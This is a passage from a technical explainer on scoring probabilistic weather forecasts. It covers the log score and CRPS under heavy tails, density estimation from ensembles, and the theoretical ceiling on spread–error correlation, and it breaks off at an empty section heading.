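The last model is clearly the best of the four. But if a forecaster issued each model with its best-estimate bounds, all four would have an infinite average log score, so the score could not rank them. Including the uncertainty about the bound in the forecast reduces the problem. In the last model, the 95% range for the bound extended above the 2021 temperature at every station, so a forecast averaged over that range would have given each of those temperatures a nonzero density.

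These were long-run statistical distributions, and Zhang and colleagues note that weather forecasts predicted the heat well several days ahead. But a daily forecast can fail in the same way if it gives zero density to values outside the range of its ensemble, and so can a yes-or-no warning that gives the event a probability of exactly 0%.

Statisticians disagree about whether infinite scores are a flaw, as Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) describe in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. Some think the threat of an infinite penalty makes forecasters consider every possible event, however unlikely, while others think it forces them to invent tiny probabilities just to avoid the penalty.

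A simple safeguard gives some support to the opponents' argument. A forecaster can mix her distribution with a small share ε of a climatological one that has no upper bound. She then scores at most −ln ε nats worse than climatology, and mixing worsens her own score by at most −ln(1 − ε) nats on any day. With a share of 1%, these limits are 4.6 and 0.01 nats. With a share of one in a million, they are 13.8 nats and almost zero. The two shares give almost the same score on ordinary days, but their scores differ by 9.2 nats when the outcome is one that her main forecast ruled out. She would rarely have evidence for preferring one share to the other.

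### When the average never settles down

Averaging over more days normally makes a score more reliable. With heavy tails this can fail even if every score is finite. Suppose a forecaster issues a normal distribution, and the outcome Y is positive with a Pareto tail, so that P(Y > y) falls off like y to the power −1/ξ. The log score grows with Y², so its mean is finite only if the mean of Y² is, and its variance is finite only if the mean of Y⁴ is. For any power k,

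$$\mathbb{E}[Y^k]=\int_0^\infty k\,y^{k-1}\,P(Y>y)\,dy .$$

For large y, the integrand behaves like y to the power k − 1 − 1/ξ, so the integral is finite only if k < 1/ξ. The score therefore has infinite variance when ξ is 1/4 or more (k = 4) and an infinite mean when ξ is 1/2 or more (k = 2).

When ξ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the average score still converges, but slowly. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(2ξ − 1), where n is the number of cases. Halving the error takes four times as much data in ordinary problems, about six times as much when ξ is 0.3, and 32 times as much when ξ is 0.4. When ξ is above 1/2, the average score tends to grow without limit as data accumulate.

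The standard error can be unreliable even when ξ is well below 1/4. An analyst estimates it from the variance of the scores, and that estimate has infinite variance when ξ is 1/8 or more, because its variance involves the eighth power of Y. The table uses the river with a location of 1,000, a scale of 300 and a shape of 0.2, whose 100-year flow was about 3,260 cubic metres per second. It compares the log score of the true distribution with that of a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, 1,246 and 549.

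| Annual maximum flow | Return period | Log score, normal | Log score, true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,264 | 100 years | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| 5,471 | 1,000 years | 36.9 | 14.0 |
| 8,964 | 10,000 years | 106 | 16.8 |

The normal distribution scores on average 0.33 nats a year worse than the true distribution. A 50-year record has a 5% chance of containing at least one flood beyond the 1,000-year flow, and a flood of just that size would worsen the normal forecast's average score by 0.58 nats. The other 95% of records contain no such flood, so most analysts would underestimate both how much worse the normal forecast is and how uncertain that estimate is.

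The problem arises when a normal forecast is scored against a heavy-tailed outcome. The true distribution's score rises by only 2.8 nats each time the flood becomes ten times rarer. For any forecast with a Pareto tail, the log score grows like the logarithm of the outcome Y, and its mean and variance are finite whatever the value of the tail's shape parameter ξ. Comparing two normal forecasts with the same spread is also safer, because the terms in Y² cancel. The difference in their scores then grows only in proportion to Y, and its variance is finite as long as ξ is below 1/2.

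### An ensemble has no density

Unlike the CRPS, the log score needs a density, which the analyst must estimate from the ensemble. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) describes one method, kernel density estimation, for samples from a statistical model. The method also works for weather ensembles. It replaces each value with a small bump and adds the bumps together, and the analyst has to choose their width.

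For the ensemble of 27, 29, 30, 31 and 33 °C, the choice makes little difference on an ordinary day but a very large difference on a hot day.

| How the density is made | Log score at 31 °C | Log score at 36 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal bumps, 0.5 °C wide | 1.71 | 19.8 |
| Normal bumps, 1 °C wide | 1.90 | 7.0 |
| Normal bumps, 2 °C wide | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| One normal curve with the ensemble's mean and spread | 1.74 | 6.1 |

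The width h of each bump is its standard deviation. Beyond the highest member, almost all the density comes from that member's bump. At a distance d above that member, the penalty is roughly d²/(2h²) plus a term that doesn't depend on d, so halving h quadruples the part that depends on distance. The analyst usually picks h to make the middle of the curve look smooth, but that choice also determines the score for extremes.

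Record-breaking outcomes often exceed every member of an ensemble forecast. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts for land areas worldwide in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of record-breaking temperatures were above every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One example was the forecast for London on 19 July 2022, made three and a half days earlier. In such cases, a log score computed from the raw ensemble would mostly depend on how the members were smoothed into a probability density.

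The Dawid–Sebastiani score avoids smoothing by using only the forecast's mean m and variance v:

$$\mathrm{DS}(F,y)=\log v+\frac{(y-m)^2}{v}.$$

For the five temperatures it is 1.64 at 31 °C and 10.39 at 36 °C. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, it equals the log score of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. It is nevertheless proper for forecasts of any shape that have a finite variance. If the true mean and variance are m₀ and v₀, the expected score is

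$$\log v+\frac{v_0+(m-m_0)^2}{v},$$

which is smallest at m = m₀ and v = v₀. It isn't strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean and variance does equally well. A forecaster who correctly predicts a heavy tail gains nothing over one who issues a normal distribution, and both pay the same quadratic penalty for outliers.

Small ensembles also do badly on this score, even when the model is sound. Suppose the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same normal distribution. With the true mean and variance, the second term of the score averages 1. With the sample mean and the usual unbiased variance estimate from five members, it averages 2.4, because the estimated variance is sometimes far too small by chance. With 50 members, it averages 1.06.

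### Unlimited rewards for spikes

The log score has no lower limit either, because a density can be arbitrarily high. This becomes a problem when the data contain exact repeated values. Suppose a station reports temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree, and a forecaster starts with a normal distribution with mean 30 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Within each tenth of a degree, she moves half the probability into a spike 0.0001 °C wide at the value the station would report. If the station reports 30.0 °C, her log score improves from 1.6 to −4.6, though she knows no more about the weather. She gains the same 6.2 nats whatever the temperature, and could gain another 2.3 by making the spikes ten times narrower.

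This is consistent with the proof that the log score is proper, because the proof assumes that the outcome has a density and rounded temperatures don't have one. The remedy is to score the probability of the interval that the rounded value represents. For a recorded temperature of 30.0 °C, that probability is F(30.05) − F(29.95), or about 0.02, which gives a score of 3.9 with or without the spikes. The CRPS doesn't need this correction, because moving half the probability by at most 0.05 °C changes the score by at most 0.03 °C.

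Many days have exactly zero rain. Some common rainfall distributions, such as a gamma distribution with a shape below 1, have a density that rises to infinity at zero. A single dry day then gives the forecast a score of minus infinity, so it ranks first regardless of how it did on wet days. A sound forecast instead gives a probability p₀ of no rain and a density f for the amount if it rains. The score is −log p₀ on a dry day and −log[(1 − p₀)f(y)] on a wet one. All forecasts being compared have to use the same convention.

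### One number for two kinds of error

Even when the log score is finite and stable, it combines errors in the forecast's centre with errors in its uncertainty. Suppose tomorrow's temperature truly follows a normal distribution with mean 30 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The three wrong forecasts in the table have almost the same expected log score, half a nat worse than that of the true distribution.

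| Forecast | Excess log score | Excess CRPS | Chance of passing 36 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 30, spread 2 (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 in 740 |
| Mean 28, spread 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 °C | 1 in 32,000 |
| Mean 30, spread 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 °C | 1 in 18 million |
| Mean 30, spread 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 °C | 1 in 9 |

A heat-warning service would need to correct each of these forecasts differently, but it can't determine the right correction from the log score. The three forecasts have different CRPS values, but the CRPS has the same limitation because other faulty forecasts share a value. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) similarly conclude from theory and simulations that a neural network's log-likelihood on test data can't separate the components of its predictive uncertainty.

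Fitting by likelihood can also hide a forecast's bias by widening its spread. If a normal forecast has a constant bias b and the true standard deviation is τ, the spread with the best expected log score is √(τ² + b²). With a bias of 2 °C and a true standard deviation of 2 °C, the best spread is 2.8 °C. This spread looks sensible because it matches the typical size of the forecaster's errors, but the weather is more predictable than she thinks.

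### How the CRPS treats very large outcomes

The CRPS avoids several of these problems because it grows only in proportion to the error. For an outcome y far above the forecast, the average distance E|X − y| is very close to y − E[X]. The distance between two draws is twice the larger minus their sum, so half the average distance between draws is E[max(X, X′)] − E[X]. Subtracting the two gives

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)\;\approx\;y-\mathbb{E}\max(X,X').$$

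As the observed value grows, the difference between two forecasts' continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS) approaches a constant, because the observed value cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. To find the constant, take the expected value of the larger of two independent draws from each forecast, then subtract one result from the other. For normal forecasts with mean 30 °C and standard deviations of 2 and 4 °C, the constant is 1.13 °C.

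| Outcome | Lead of the wider forecast, log score | Lead of the wider forecast, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 36 °C | 2.7 | 0.90 °C |
| 40 °C | 8.7 | 1.11 °C |
| 50 °C | 36.8 | 1.13 °C |

This makes comparisons robust. In the year with one extreme day, the normal forecast would build up an expected CRPS lead of about 1.1 over the Student t forecast. The extreme day could reduce that lead by at most 0.13, however large the outcome, so about nine such days would be needed to reverse the ranking.

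The same property makes the CRPS very insensitive to the shape of the tail. If the normal forecast's standard deviation is 1.227 instead of 1, the larger of two draws has the same average under both forecasts. An outcome of 6 then gives a CRPS of 5.308 for the normal forecast and 5.311 for the Student t. The normal forecast scores slightly better, even though it assigned a probability of 1 in 2 million to an outcome of 6 or more, compared with 1 in 1,080 for the Student t. If outcomes follow the Student t, the normal forecast's average CRPS is only about 0.2% worse, while the log score gives the true distribution a lead of 0.05 nats a day, or 18 nats over a year. No proper score can guarantee that a tail is right, but the log score responds strongly to outcomes to which the forecast assigned almost no probability.

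### Fitting by likelihood and by CRPS

If a model can reproduce the true distribution, tuning it on either score will find that distribution, given enough data. If it can't, the two scores generally lead to different spreads.

Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution with mean zero to outcomes that follow the Student t distribution. Fitting by likelihood gives a standard deviation of 1.29, the same as that of the outcomes. Fitting by CRPS gives 1.14, because CRPS puts less weight on the rare large outcomes.

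| Distribution | Spread | Outcomes inside the central 90% interval | Chance of passing 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t (true) | 1.29 | 90% | 1 in 1,080 |
| Normal, fitted by likelihood | 1.29 | 91.3% | 1 in 600,000 |
| Normal, fitted by CRPS | 1.14 | 88.1% | 1 in 14 million |

The likelihood fit is too wide for ordinary days, the CRPS fit is too narrow, and both give the extreme far too low a probability. When ξ is 1/2 or more, the outcomes have infinite variance, so the likelihood fit keeps widening as data accumulate.

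Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found this pattern in real temperature forecasts. They used ECMWF's 50-member ensemble and six years of observations from 11 places in central Europe, and let the mean and spread of the fitted distribution depend on those of the ensemble. At one Alpine site, normal distributions fitted by likelihood were too wide, so too many observations fell in the middle of the forecast distribution. Normal distributions fitted by CRPS were sharper and matched the observations better in the middle, but too many observations fell in the tails.

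Changing the distribution helped more than changing the score. With a Student t in place of the normal, fitting by likelihood and fitting by CRPS gave almost the same forecasts, and both were much better calibrated. Across 311 combinations of place and lead time, the Student t beat the normal on log score in 97% of cases when both were fitted by likelihood, and on CRPS in 80% when both were fitted by CRPS. The Student t's tails were sometimes too heavy, and for forecasts 18 hours ahead a logistic distribution, whose tails are heavier than the normal's but lighter than the Student t's, was better calibrated. In simulations where the model was correct, fitting by likelihood gave slightly more precise parameter estimates. Gebetsberger and colleagues conclude that disagreement between the two fits is a sign that the distribution has the wrong shape.

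Buchweitz and colleagues proved a more general result about spread. The excess CRPS of a forecast F when the truth is G is the integral of (F − G)². Swapping F and G leaves this integral unchanged, and stretching both distributions by a factor of two doubles it. So a forecast with twice the true spread has twice the excess CRPS of one with half the true spread, whatever the shape of the distribution. More generally, a forecast that is too narrow always gets a better expected CRPS than one that is too wide by the same factor.

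When two forecasts are equally wrong in opposite directions, the log score usually favours the one with too much spread. It does so for normal, exponential and gamma distributions, but it favours too little spread for the inverse gamma and neither for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. For a Pareto distribution, it favours a tail that is too heavy. If the true tail parameter ξ is 0.2, a forecast with ξ = 0.4 scores 0.19 nats worse on average than the true distribution, and one with ξ = 0.1 scores 0.31 nats worse.

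Buchweitz and colleagues checked the pattern on 30 climate models, comparing their simulated summer temperature maxima for 1950–2014 with observations at 3,055 grid points. After removing each model's error in the mean, they changed its spread. Replacing a spread that was too wide by some factor with one too narrow by the same factor improved the average excess CRPS for all 30 models, and the reverse change, from too narrow to too wide, improved the average excess log score for all 30.

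Fitting by CRPS doesn't always harm forecasts of extremes. When Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir fitted their peak-wind model by likelihood, by CRPS and by a Bayesian method, the Bayesian forecasts had the best overall skill, but the CRPS forecasts were the sharpest and performed best at high thresholds. In the 2026 comparison by Wessel and colleagues, WeatherNext2, a more recent AI weather model trained on the CRPS, slightly overpredicted heat records, with about 97% as many occurring as its forecasts implied. When a model can represent the true distribution closely, it matters less whether the score used to fit it penalizes forecasts more for being too narrow or too wide.

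## How strongly should a forecast's uncertainty correlate with its error?

The log score and the CRPS measure the centre and the width of a forecast together. To test the width by itself, forecasters often correlate the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean over many days, expecting larger errors on days when the ensemble is wide. Even a perfect forecast may reach a correlation of only 0.4, so a value far below 1 does not necessarily mean the forecast is poor.

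In a hypothetical town, half the days are settled and half are unsettled. The true standard deviation of the temperature around its forecast mean is 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled ones, and a forecaster issues the correct normal distribution every day. Her average absolute error is 0.8 °C on settled days and 2.4 °C on unsettled days, so the spread of her forecasts is an excellent guide to the typical error. But her error is below 1 °C on 26% of unsettled days, and a random settled day has a larger error than a random unsettled day about one time in five. The correlation between her spread and her absolute error is therefore only 0.51, and no other statement of uncertainty would raise it.

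### Each error is a single draw

*Spread skill correlation*, an entry in the Glossary of Meteorology, also explains the low correlation by noting that spread estimates the expected size of the error, not the error in an individual case. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace the confusion to treating forecast uncertainty and forecast error as the same thing. The uncertainty is a distribution of possible errors, and each forecast's actual error is one draw from it.

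Grouping days with similar ensemble variance makes it possible to estimate the distribution of their errors. In *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues simulated 100,000 forecasts from a 20-member ensemble whose members and errors came from the same distribution. They sorted the forecasts by ensemble variance, divided them into groups of 1,000, and compared each group's average ensemble variance with the variance of its errors. The squared correlation was 0.94. Without grouping, the squared correlation between ensemble variance and squared error for the same forecasts works out at about 0.08.

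### The ceiling for a perfect forecast

Suppose that the error of the forecast mean is e = sZ, where s is the day's spread and Z is a standard normal draw independent of s. The average of |Z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,|e|)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\mathrm{Var}(s),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(|e|)=\mathbb{E}[s^2]-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[s]^2 .$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations and squaring gives

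$$\rho^2=\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,(1-g)}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,g},\qquad g=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} .$$

The ratio g is 1 when the spread is the same every day and falls towards 0 as the spread becomes more variable. Nothing else enters the formula. If the spread is log-normal, so that its logarithm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation b, then g = exp(−b²) and

$$\rho^2=\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\bigl(1-e^{-b^2}\bigr)}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-b^2}} .$$

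This log-normal model comes from Houtekamer's 1993 paper *Global and Local Skill Forecasts*.

| b | Two thirds of days have a spread within this factor of the median | Correlation for a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.72 |
| Limit | – | 0.80 |

These values are upper limits. Suppose the true standard deviation of the error is s, but the forecaster states a different spread u that carries no information about the error beyond what s provides. The correlation between u and the absolute error is then the upper limit multiplied by the correlation between u and s. The latter can't exceed 1, so u can't correlate with the absolute error more strongly than s does.

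According to Grimit and Mass, b typically lies between 0.3 and 0.5 in real ensembles, which puts the ceiling between 0.36 and 0.53. The ceiling can be much lower, as at Heathrow. Jewson estimated that the calibrated standard deviation there varied by 5% to 20% of its average, so a perfect forecast would have had a correlation between 0.07 and 0.25.

The spread can be useful even when the ceiling on its correlation with the error is modest. When b is 0.5, the typical error on a day whose spread is at the 95th percentile is about five times that on a day at the 5th percentile, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the forecast. The gain averaged over all days is much smaller. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble with b = 0.5. Using each day's ensemble to predict the error improved the CRPS by 6% over using the same error distribution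 every day. Most of the benefit came on days with unusually large or small spread.

### Predictability varies from place to place

The highest achievable correlation between a forecast's uncertainty and its error depends on how much the predictability of the weather changes from day to day, which forecasters can't control. In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) found that in the operational ensemble of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), the geographical pattern of the relationship between spread and skill was related to the pattern of day-to-day variability in spread, as the theory predicts. They also argued that spread is most useful as a predictor when it is far from its usual value at a location, but that establishing what counts as extreme there requires a large sample.

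Two winters of operational forecasts were too few to explain the pattern. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes a follow-up that ran a simplified model of the atmosphere for 21 winters. In three-day forecasts of the upper-level flow, spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic. Slow shifts in the jet streams make the flow there more stable in some weeks than in others. In the most variable regions b exceeded 0.28, which puts the ceiling on the correlation above 0.34. A forecasting centre could therefore get a higher correlation over the eastern Atlantic than over a region with steadier weather, even if its ensemble were perfect in both.

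The choice of cases has a similar effect. Suppose a perfect forecast has b = 0.2 at each of two lead times, with a median spread of 1 °C at the shorter and 3 °C at the longer. The correlation is 0.25 at either lead time alone but 0.54 if an analyst pools them. Most of the increase occurs because forecasting is harder at the longer lead time. A forecaster who ignored the ensemble and issued one fixed spread for each lead time would still get a correlation of 0.49 on the pooled data.

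Pooling may be one reason some published correlations exceed the 0.36 to 0.53 that typical values of b imply. Grimit and Mass reviewed more than a dozen studies of forecasts ranging from hurricane tracks to rainfall and found that correlations generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) computes the correlation separately at each lead time instead of pooling them. It requires only that the correlation be significantly above zero, since even a perfect ensemble would not reach 1.

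### Squared errors and heavy tails

Some analysts correlate the ensemble variance with the squared error instead. The derivation is the same, except that the result now depends on the fourth moment of the standardised error Z, which is the error divided by the true spread. When Z has mean 0 and variance 1, its fourth moment κ = E[Z⁴] is its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. Then

$$\rho^2=\frac{1-h}{\kappa-h},\qquad h=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^4]} ,$$

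and h = exp(−4b²) for log-normal spread. As the spread becomes more variable, h goes to 0 and the correlation rises to a limit of 1/√κ. For normal errors κ is 3, so the limit is 0.58. For Student t errors with ν degrees of freedom κ is 3 + 6/(ν − 4), so with 5 degrees of freedom κ is 9 and the limit falls to 0.33.

The correlation of spread with absolute error is less sensitive to the tail. Its formula stays the same except that the square of the mean of |Z| replaces 2/π. For Student t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, this value is 0.54 instead of 0.64.

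| b | Absolute error, normal | Absolute error, Student t | Squared error, normal | Squared error, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Every entry is for a forecaster who states the exact standard deviation of her error every day. With b = 0.5, she would get a correlation of 0.27 between variance and squared error if her errors followed the Student t, but the same correlation would be a poor result if errors were normal. These figures are derived mathematically rather than estimated from weather data, on the assumption that the standardised error has the same distribution every day.

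With 4 or fewer degrees of freedom (a tail parameter ξ of 1/4 or more), the fourth moment is infinite and the squared-error version of the correlation has no meaningful value. An analyst can still compute a correlation from a finite sample, but the variance of the squared errors keeps growing as data accumulate, so the correlation drifts towards zero however good the forecast is. At any sample size, it depends heavily on the few largest errors.

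A single large error can cause much of this drop in correlation, even if the rest of the year's errors are normal. Suppose the median spread is 1 °C, b is 0.5 and errors are normal, so that the correlation of variance with squared error is 0.49. If one day of the year is replaced with a day of average variance and an error of 10 °C, that correlation drops to 0.32, while the correlation of spread with absolute error drops only from 0.53 to 0.47.

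Taking logarithms of both spread and absolute error gives more protection. For normal errors the ceiling becomes

$$\rho=\frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2+\pi^2/8}} ,$$

which is 0.41 when b is 0.5, and 0.39 for the Student t. This version has a limit of 1 instead of 0.80, so even the familiar claim that the correlation can't exceed 0.80 holds only for one choice of measures. Its drawback is that the logarithm gives great weight to errors very close to zero, which are mostly luck.

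Most published evidence on heavy tails comes from outside meteorology. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, examined nine sets of machine-learning predictions of chemical and material properties, each with a stated uncertainty. To estimate the correlation a calibrated model would have, he kept the stated uncertainties and simulated matching errors, drawing the standardised errors from either a normal or a Student t distribution. The expected correlation varied strongly between datasets. It also changed with the assumed distribution, most clearly where the correlation was high. The real standardised errors were clearly not normal in seven or eight of the nine datasets.

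Pernot concludes that when the shape of the errors is unknown, analysts can only check that the correlation is positive, and that comparing its value between datasets makes little sense. He recommends rank correlation to limit the influence of outliers, though it also has no fixed target. His conclusion is a little too pessimistic for weather forecasts, because his datasets gave only a standard deviation for each prediction. An ensemble also gives the shape of the forecast distribution, which an analyst can use to calculate the ceiling on the correlation.

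Even with a large dataset, a confidence interval can be unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. In a companion paper, *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) simulated datasets of 5,000 calibrated predictions and computed the mean squared standardised error, which should be 1. He estimated a 95% interval for each dataset by bootstrapping, or recomputing the statistic on random resamples of the data. The intervals became unreliable when the errors had fewer than 6 degrees of freedom, and with 2.1 they contained the correct value only about 65% of the time. A correlation that uses squared errors also involves the fourth powers of the errors, so its intervals are likely to become unreliable with less heavy tails.

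Heavy-tailed errors don't always mean a low κ-based ceiling, because κ describes errors after each is divided by its true spread. Normal errors whose spread varies from day to day also have heavy tails when pooled. Pernot gives the standard example, in which the variances follow an inverse gamma distribution and the pooled errors follow a Student t distribution exactly, even though each day's error is normal. A histogram of raw errors therefore can't show which ceiling applies.

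### Small ensembles lower the ceiling further

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the true spread. An ensemble only estimates it, and with few members the estimate is noisy. Some of the widest ensembles are wide by chance, and the errors on those days are smaller than the spread suggests. The narrowest ensembles have the opposite problem.

For m members and normal errors, the noise multiplies the correlation between variance and squared error by √λ, where

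$$\lambda=\frac{1-h}{1-h+2/(m-1)} .$$

If b is 0.3, the correlation for a perfect ensemble is 0.36 with unlimited members, 0.34 with 50, 0.28 with ten and 0.22 with five. A five-member ensemble would therefore have a much lower correlation than a 50-member one, even if the underlying models were the same.

The factor λ is also the slope of a straight line fitted to squared error against ensemble variance, after a small correction for the error in the ensemble mean. With unlimited members, the slope would be 1. For the 20-member simulation by Kolczynski and colleagues, the formula gives 0.70, and they found 0.71. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, showed the same flattening with 200,000 simulated forecasts that were reliable by construction, and found that it substantially affects ECMWF's temperature forecasts for the weeks ahead. They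 warn against treating a shallow slope as a fault in the forecast without accounting for ensemble size.

### Dividing by the ceiling

If the ceiling changes with the place, the season, the error distribution and the ensemble size, an obvious remedy is to report the correlation as a share of it. Hopson developed this idea over several years. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, estimate the ceiling without assuming any particular distribution. They pick one ensemble member at random each day, treat it as the observation, and recompute the correlation. Since the substitute observation comes from the ensemble itself, the result shows what the correlation would be if the ensemble were perfect. Their skill score is

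$$\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}-r_{\text{reference}}}{r_{\text{perfect}}-r_{\text{reference}}}\times 100\% ,$$

where the reference can be a fixed distribution of errors, for which the correlation is zero.

In ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the catchment of the Brahmaputra, which flows through India and Bangladesh, the correlation between spread and error was similar one day ahead (0.33) and ten days ahead (0.36). But the highest possible correlation fell from 0.68 at one day to 0.49 at ten. With a reference of zero, the ensemble therefore achieved 49% of what was possible at one day and 73% at ten.

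In the same comparison, a simple statistical model that based its uncertainty only on the ensemble-mean rainfall outperformed the ensemble's own spread on the normalized correlation. Errors in millimetres tend to be larger for heavy rain than for light rain, and this alone may explain much of the correlation. A constant error distribution is therefore too easy a reference to beat for rain or river flow.

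The normalized score also has a weakness, because its ceiling is calculated from the ensemble's spread rather than the true uncertainty, which nobody observes. Suppose the true spread has b = 0.3 and a forecaster knows it exactly, but shrinks each day's value halfway towards the average. Her correlation is still 0.36, because linear rescaling doesn't change a correlation. But the ceiling calculated from her flattened spread is only 0.20, so she appears to achieve about 180% of what is possible. An ensemble whose spread varies too much gets too low a score.

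For this reason, Hopson's *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) pairs the normalized correlation with a second measure based on g, the ratio in the derivation above that controls the correlation's ceiling. This measure shows whether the spread varies enough to be useful. If g is close to 1, a fixed error distribution would work almost as well as an ensemble and require far less computation.

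Hopson tried both measures on two operational systems. *Verifying and Postprocesing the Ensemble Spread-Error Relationship* (Hopson, Knievel and colleagues, 2013) describes them as a 30-member ensemble of temperature forecasts for the western United States, run for the US Army, and a 51-member ensemble of Brahmaputra river flow, run for flood forecasting in Bangladesh. Both use quantile regression, which fits each percentile of the forecast separately to past observations. Hopson found that such postprocessing could raise the relationship between spread and error to the level of a perfect ensemble, but with a loss of potential information from the varying spread. The corrected forecasts came closer to the perfect-ensemble level partly because that level had fallen.

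In *Ensemble Forecasts with Useful Skill-Spread Relationships* (2014), Hopson suggests that too little variation in spread is often the more fundamental limit in practice, however well calibrated the ensemble is. An analyst can't tell from a low g alone whether the model is missing real changes in predictability or the weather there is about equally predictable every day.

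## What does the correlation between uncertainty and error leave out?

A correlation between spread and error, even the highest possible one, shows only that errors tend to be larger when the forecaster states more uncertainty, not whether she states the right amount. If she divides every spread by ten, the correlation stays the same, but her forecasts become almost useless.

The log score shows how much worse they become. Suppose errors are normal with standard deviation s, and she states cs instead. Her expected log score then exceeds that of the true distribution by

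$$\ln c+\frac{1}{2c^2}-\frac12 .$$

If the forecaster multiplies every spread by c = 0.1, the correlation is unchanged, but her expected log score worsens by −2.3 + 50 − 0.5, or about 47 nats per forecast. Her 90% intervals then contain the outcome only 13% of the time. The expected CRPS rises by just 32%, because it penalizes narrow forecasts lightly. If she multiplies every spread by ten instead, the correlation is again unchanged, and the expected log score worsens by 1.8 nats.

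Milder versions of this fault occur in practice. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tests neural networks that predict the air pressure on car bodies. For one body shape, one method's errors were typically 4.3 times its stated spread, yet the rank correlation between error and spread was 0.56. Multiplying every spread by 4.3 would improve the method's average normal log score by 7.2 nats without changing the rank correlation.

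A correction can change the correlation only if it varies from case to case. In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) distinguish between uniform and case-by-case corrections for predicted forces between atoms. Standard conformal prediction, which widens intervals until they contain the outcome often enough, multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor. When they let the factor depend on each atom's surroundings, the correlation rose sharply.

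### A perfect forecast with no correlation

Suppose the temperature in a town always has a standard deviation of 1 °C around its forecast mean, and a forecaster states exactly that. Her forecast is perfect, but her spread never varies, so it can't correlate with anything. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined. A perfect ensemble's spread would vary a little by chance, and its correlation would be about zero.)

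The forecaster could raise the correlation by making her forecasts worse. Suppose she tosses a coin each morning. On heads, she adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 °C to her mean and widens her spread to 3.2 °C to account for the added error. Her correlation rises to 0.52, but her expected log score worsens by 0.58 nats a day.

The correlation doesn't measure how good the forecast mean is, and the mean often matters more. Jewson compares a case where only the expected temperature changes from day to day, which makes forecasts of the uncertainty useless, with one where only the uncertainty changes, which makes them very useful. To see which is closer to reality, he divided the day-to-day variation in the calibrated spread by the variation in the forecast mean. At Heathrow this ratio was small at every lead time and smallest at the shortest, so the real forecasts were much closer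 to the first case.

### Pooling calm and stormy places

Pooling places can create correlation without any day-to-day skill, just as pooling lead times did in the previous section. For example, two regions could replace the settled and unsettled days of that section's hypothetical town, with a true standard deviation that is always 1 °C in one region and always 3 °C in the other. If a forecaster issues one fixed spread for each region, her spread has no correlation with the error within either region, but pooling the two gives a correlation of 0.51, the same as a perfect forecaster gets in the town.

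Maps of forecast spread and absolute error can agree even when the forecasts are unreliable. *Tyche* (2026), which introduces an AI weather model, compares such maps for forecasts five days ahead and treats their agreement, for example over the Southern Ocean, as evidence of reliability. But the Southern Ocean is stormy all year, so a fixed map of the average error at each place would show some of the same agreement.

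Pooling can also hide skill. Suppose a forecaster tracks daily changes in uncertainty perfectly in both regions, with log-normal spreads and b = 0.5, but her spreads in the stormy region are all three times too small. The correlation is 0.53 within each region but 0.43 when the regions are pooled. Computing the correlation separately for each place, season and lead time avoids this. Medical imaging has a similar problem, and *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports correlations for separate regions of the image as well as for the whole.

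### Which tail is at risk

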